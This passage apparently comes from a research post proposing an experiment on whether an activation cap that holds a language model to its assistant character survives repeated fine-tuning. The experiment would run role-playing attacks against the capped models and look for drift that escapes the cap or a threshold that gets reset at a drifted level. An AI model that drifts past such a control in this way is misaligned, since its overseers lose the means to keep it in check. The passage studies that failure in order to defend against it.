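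A direct test could start with Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, for which a working cap already exists. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the model 20 times in a row, some on ordinary chats and others on chats that had drifted away from the assistant character. After each update, they would run the same role-playing attacks and long conversations with no cap, with the original cap, and with a cap whose direction and threshold they had remeasured. A cap along a random direction would be the control. The researchers would also need to test general ability and record how often each cap took effect.

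If the original cap failed but the new one worked, the assistant signal had probably moved, as signals did in most of Duan's tests. If both failed, the bad behavior might no longer depend on that direction, in which case measuring the direction again wouldn't help. The researchers could also train some copies with a cap on. This might keep drift out of the weights, or training might produce drift that the cap doesn't block.

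Lu and colleagues set their threshold close to the assistant's average projection. If that average drifted from 5 to 3 over 20 updates, resetting the threshold the same way would put it near 3, and the cap would hold the model at its drifted level. The researchers would need to base the new threshold on replies that independent judges considered acceptable, even if the updated model rarely produced them.
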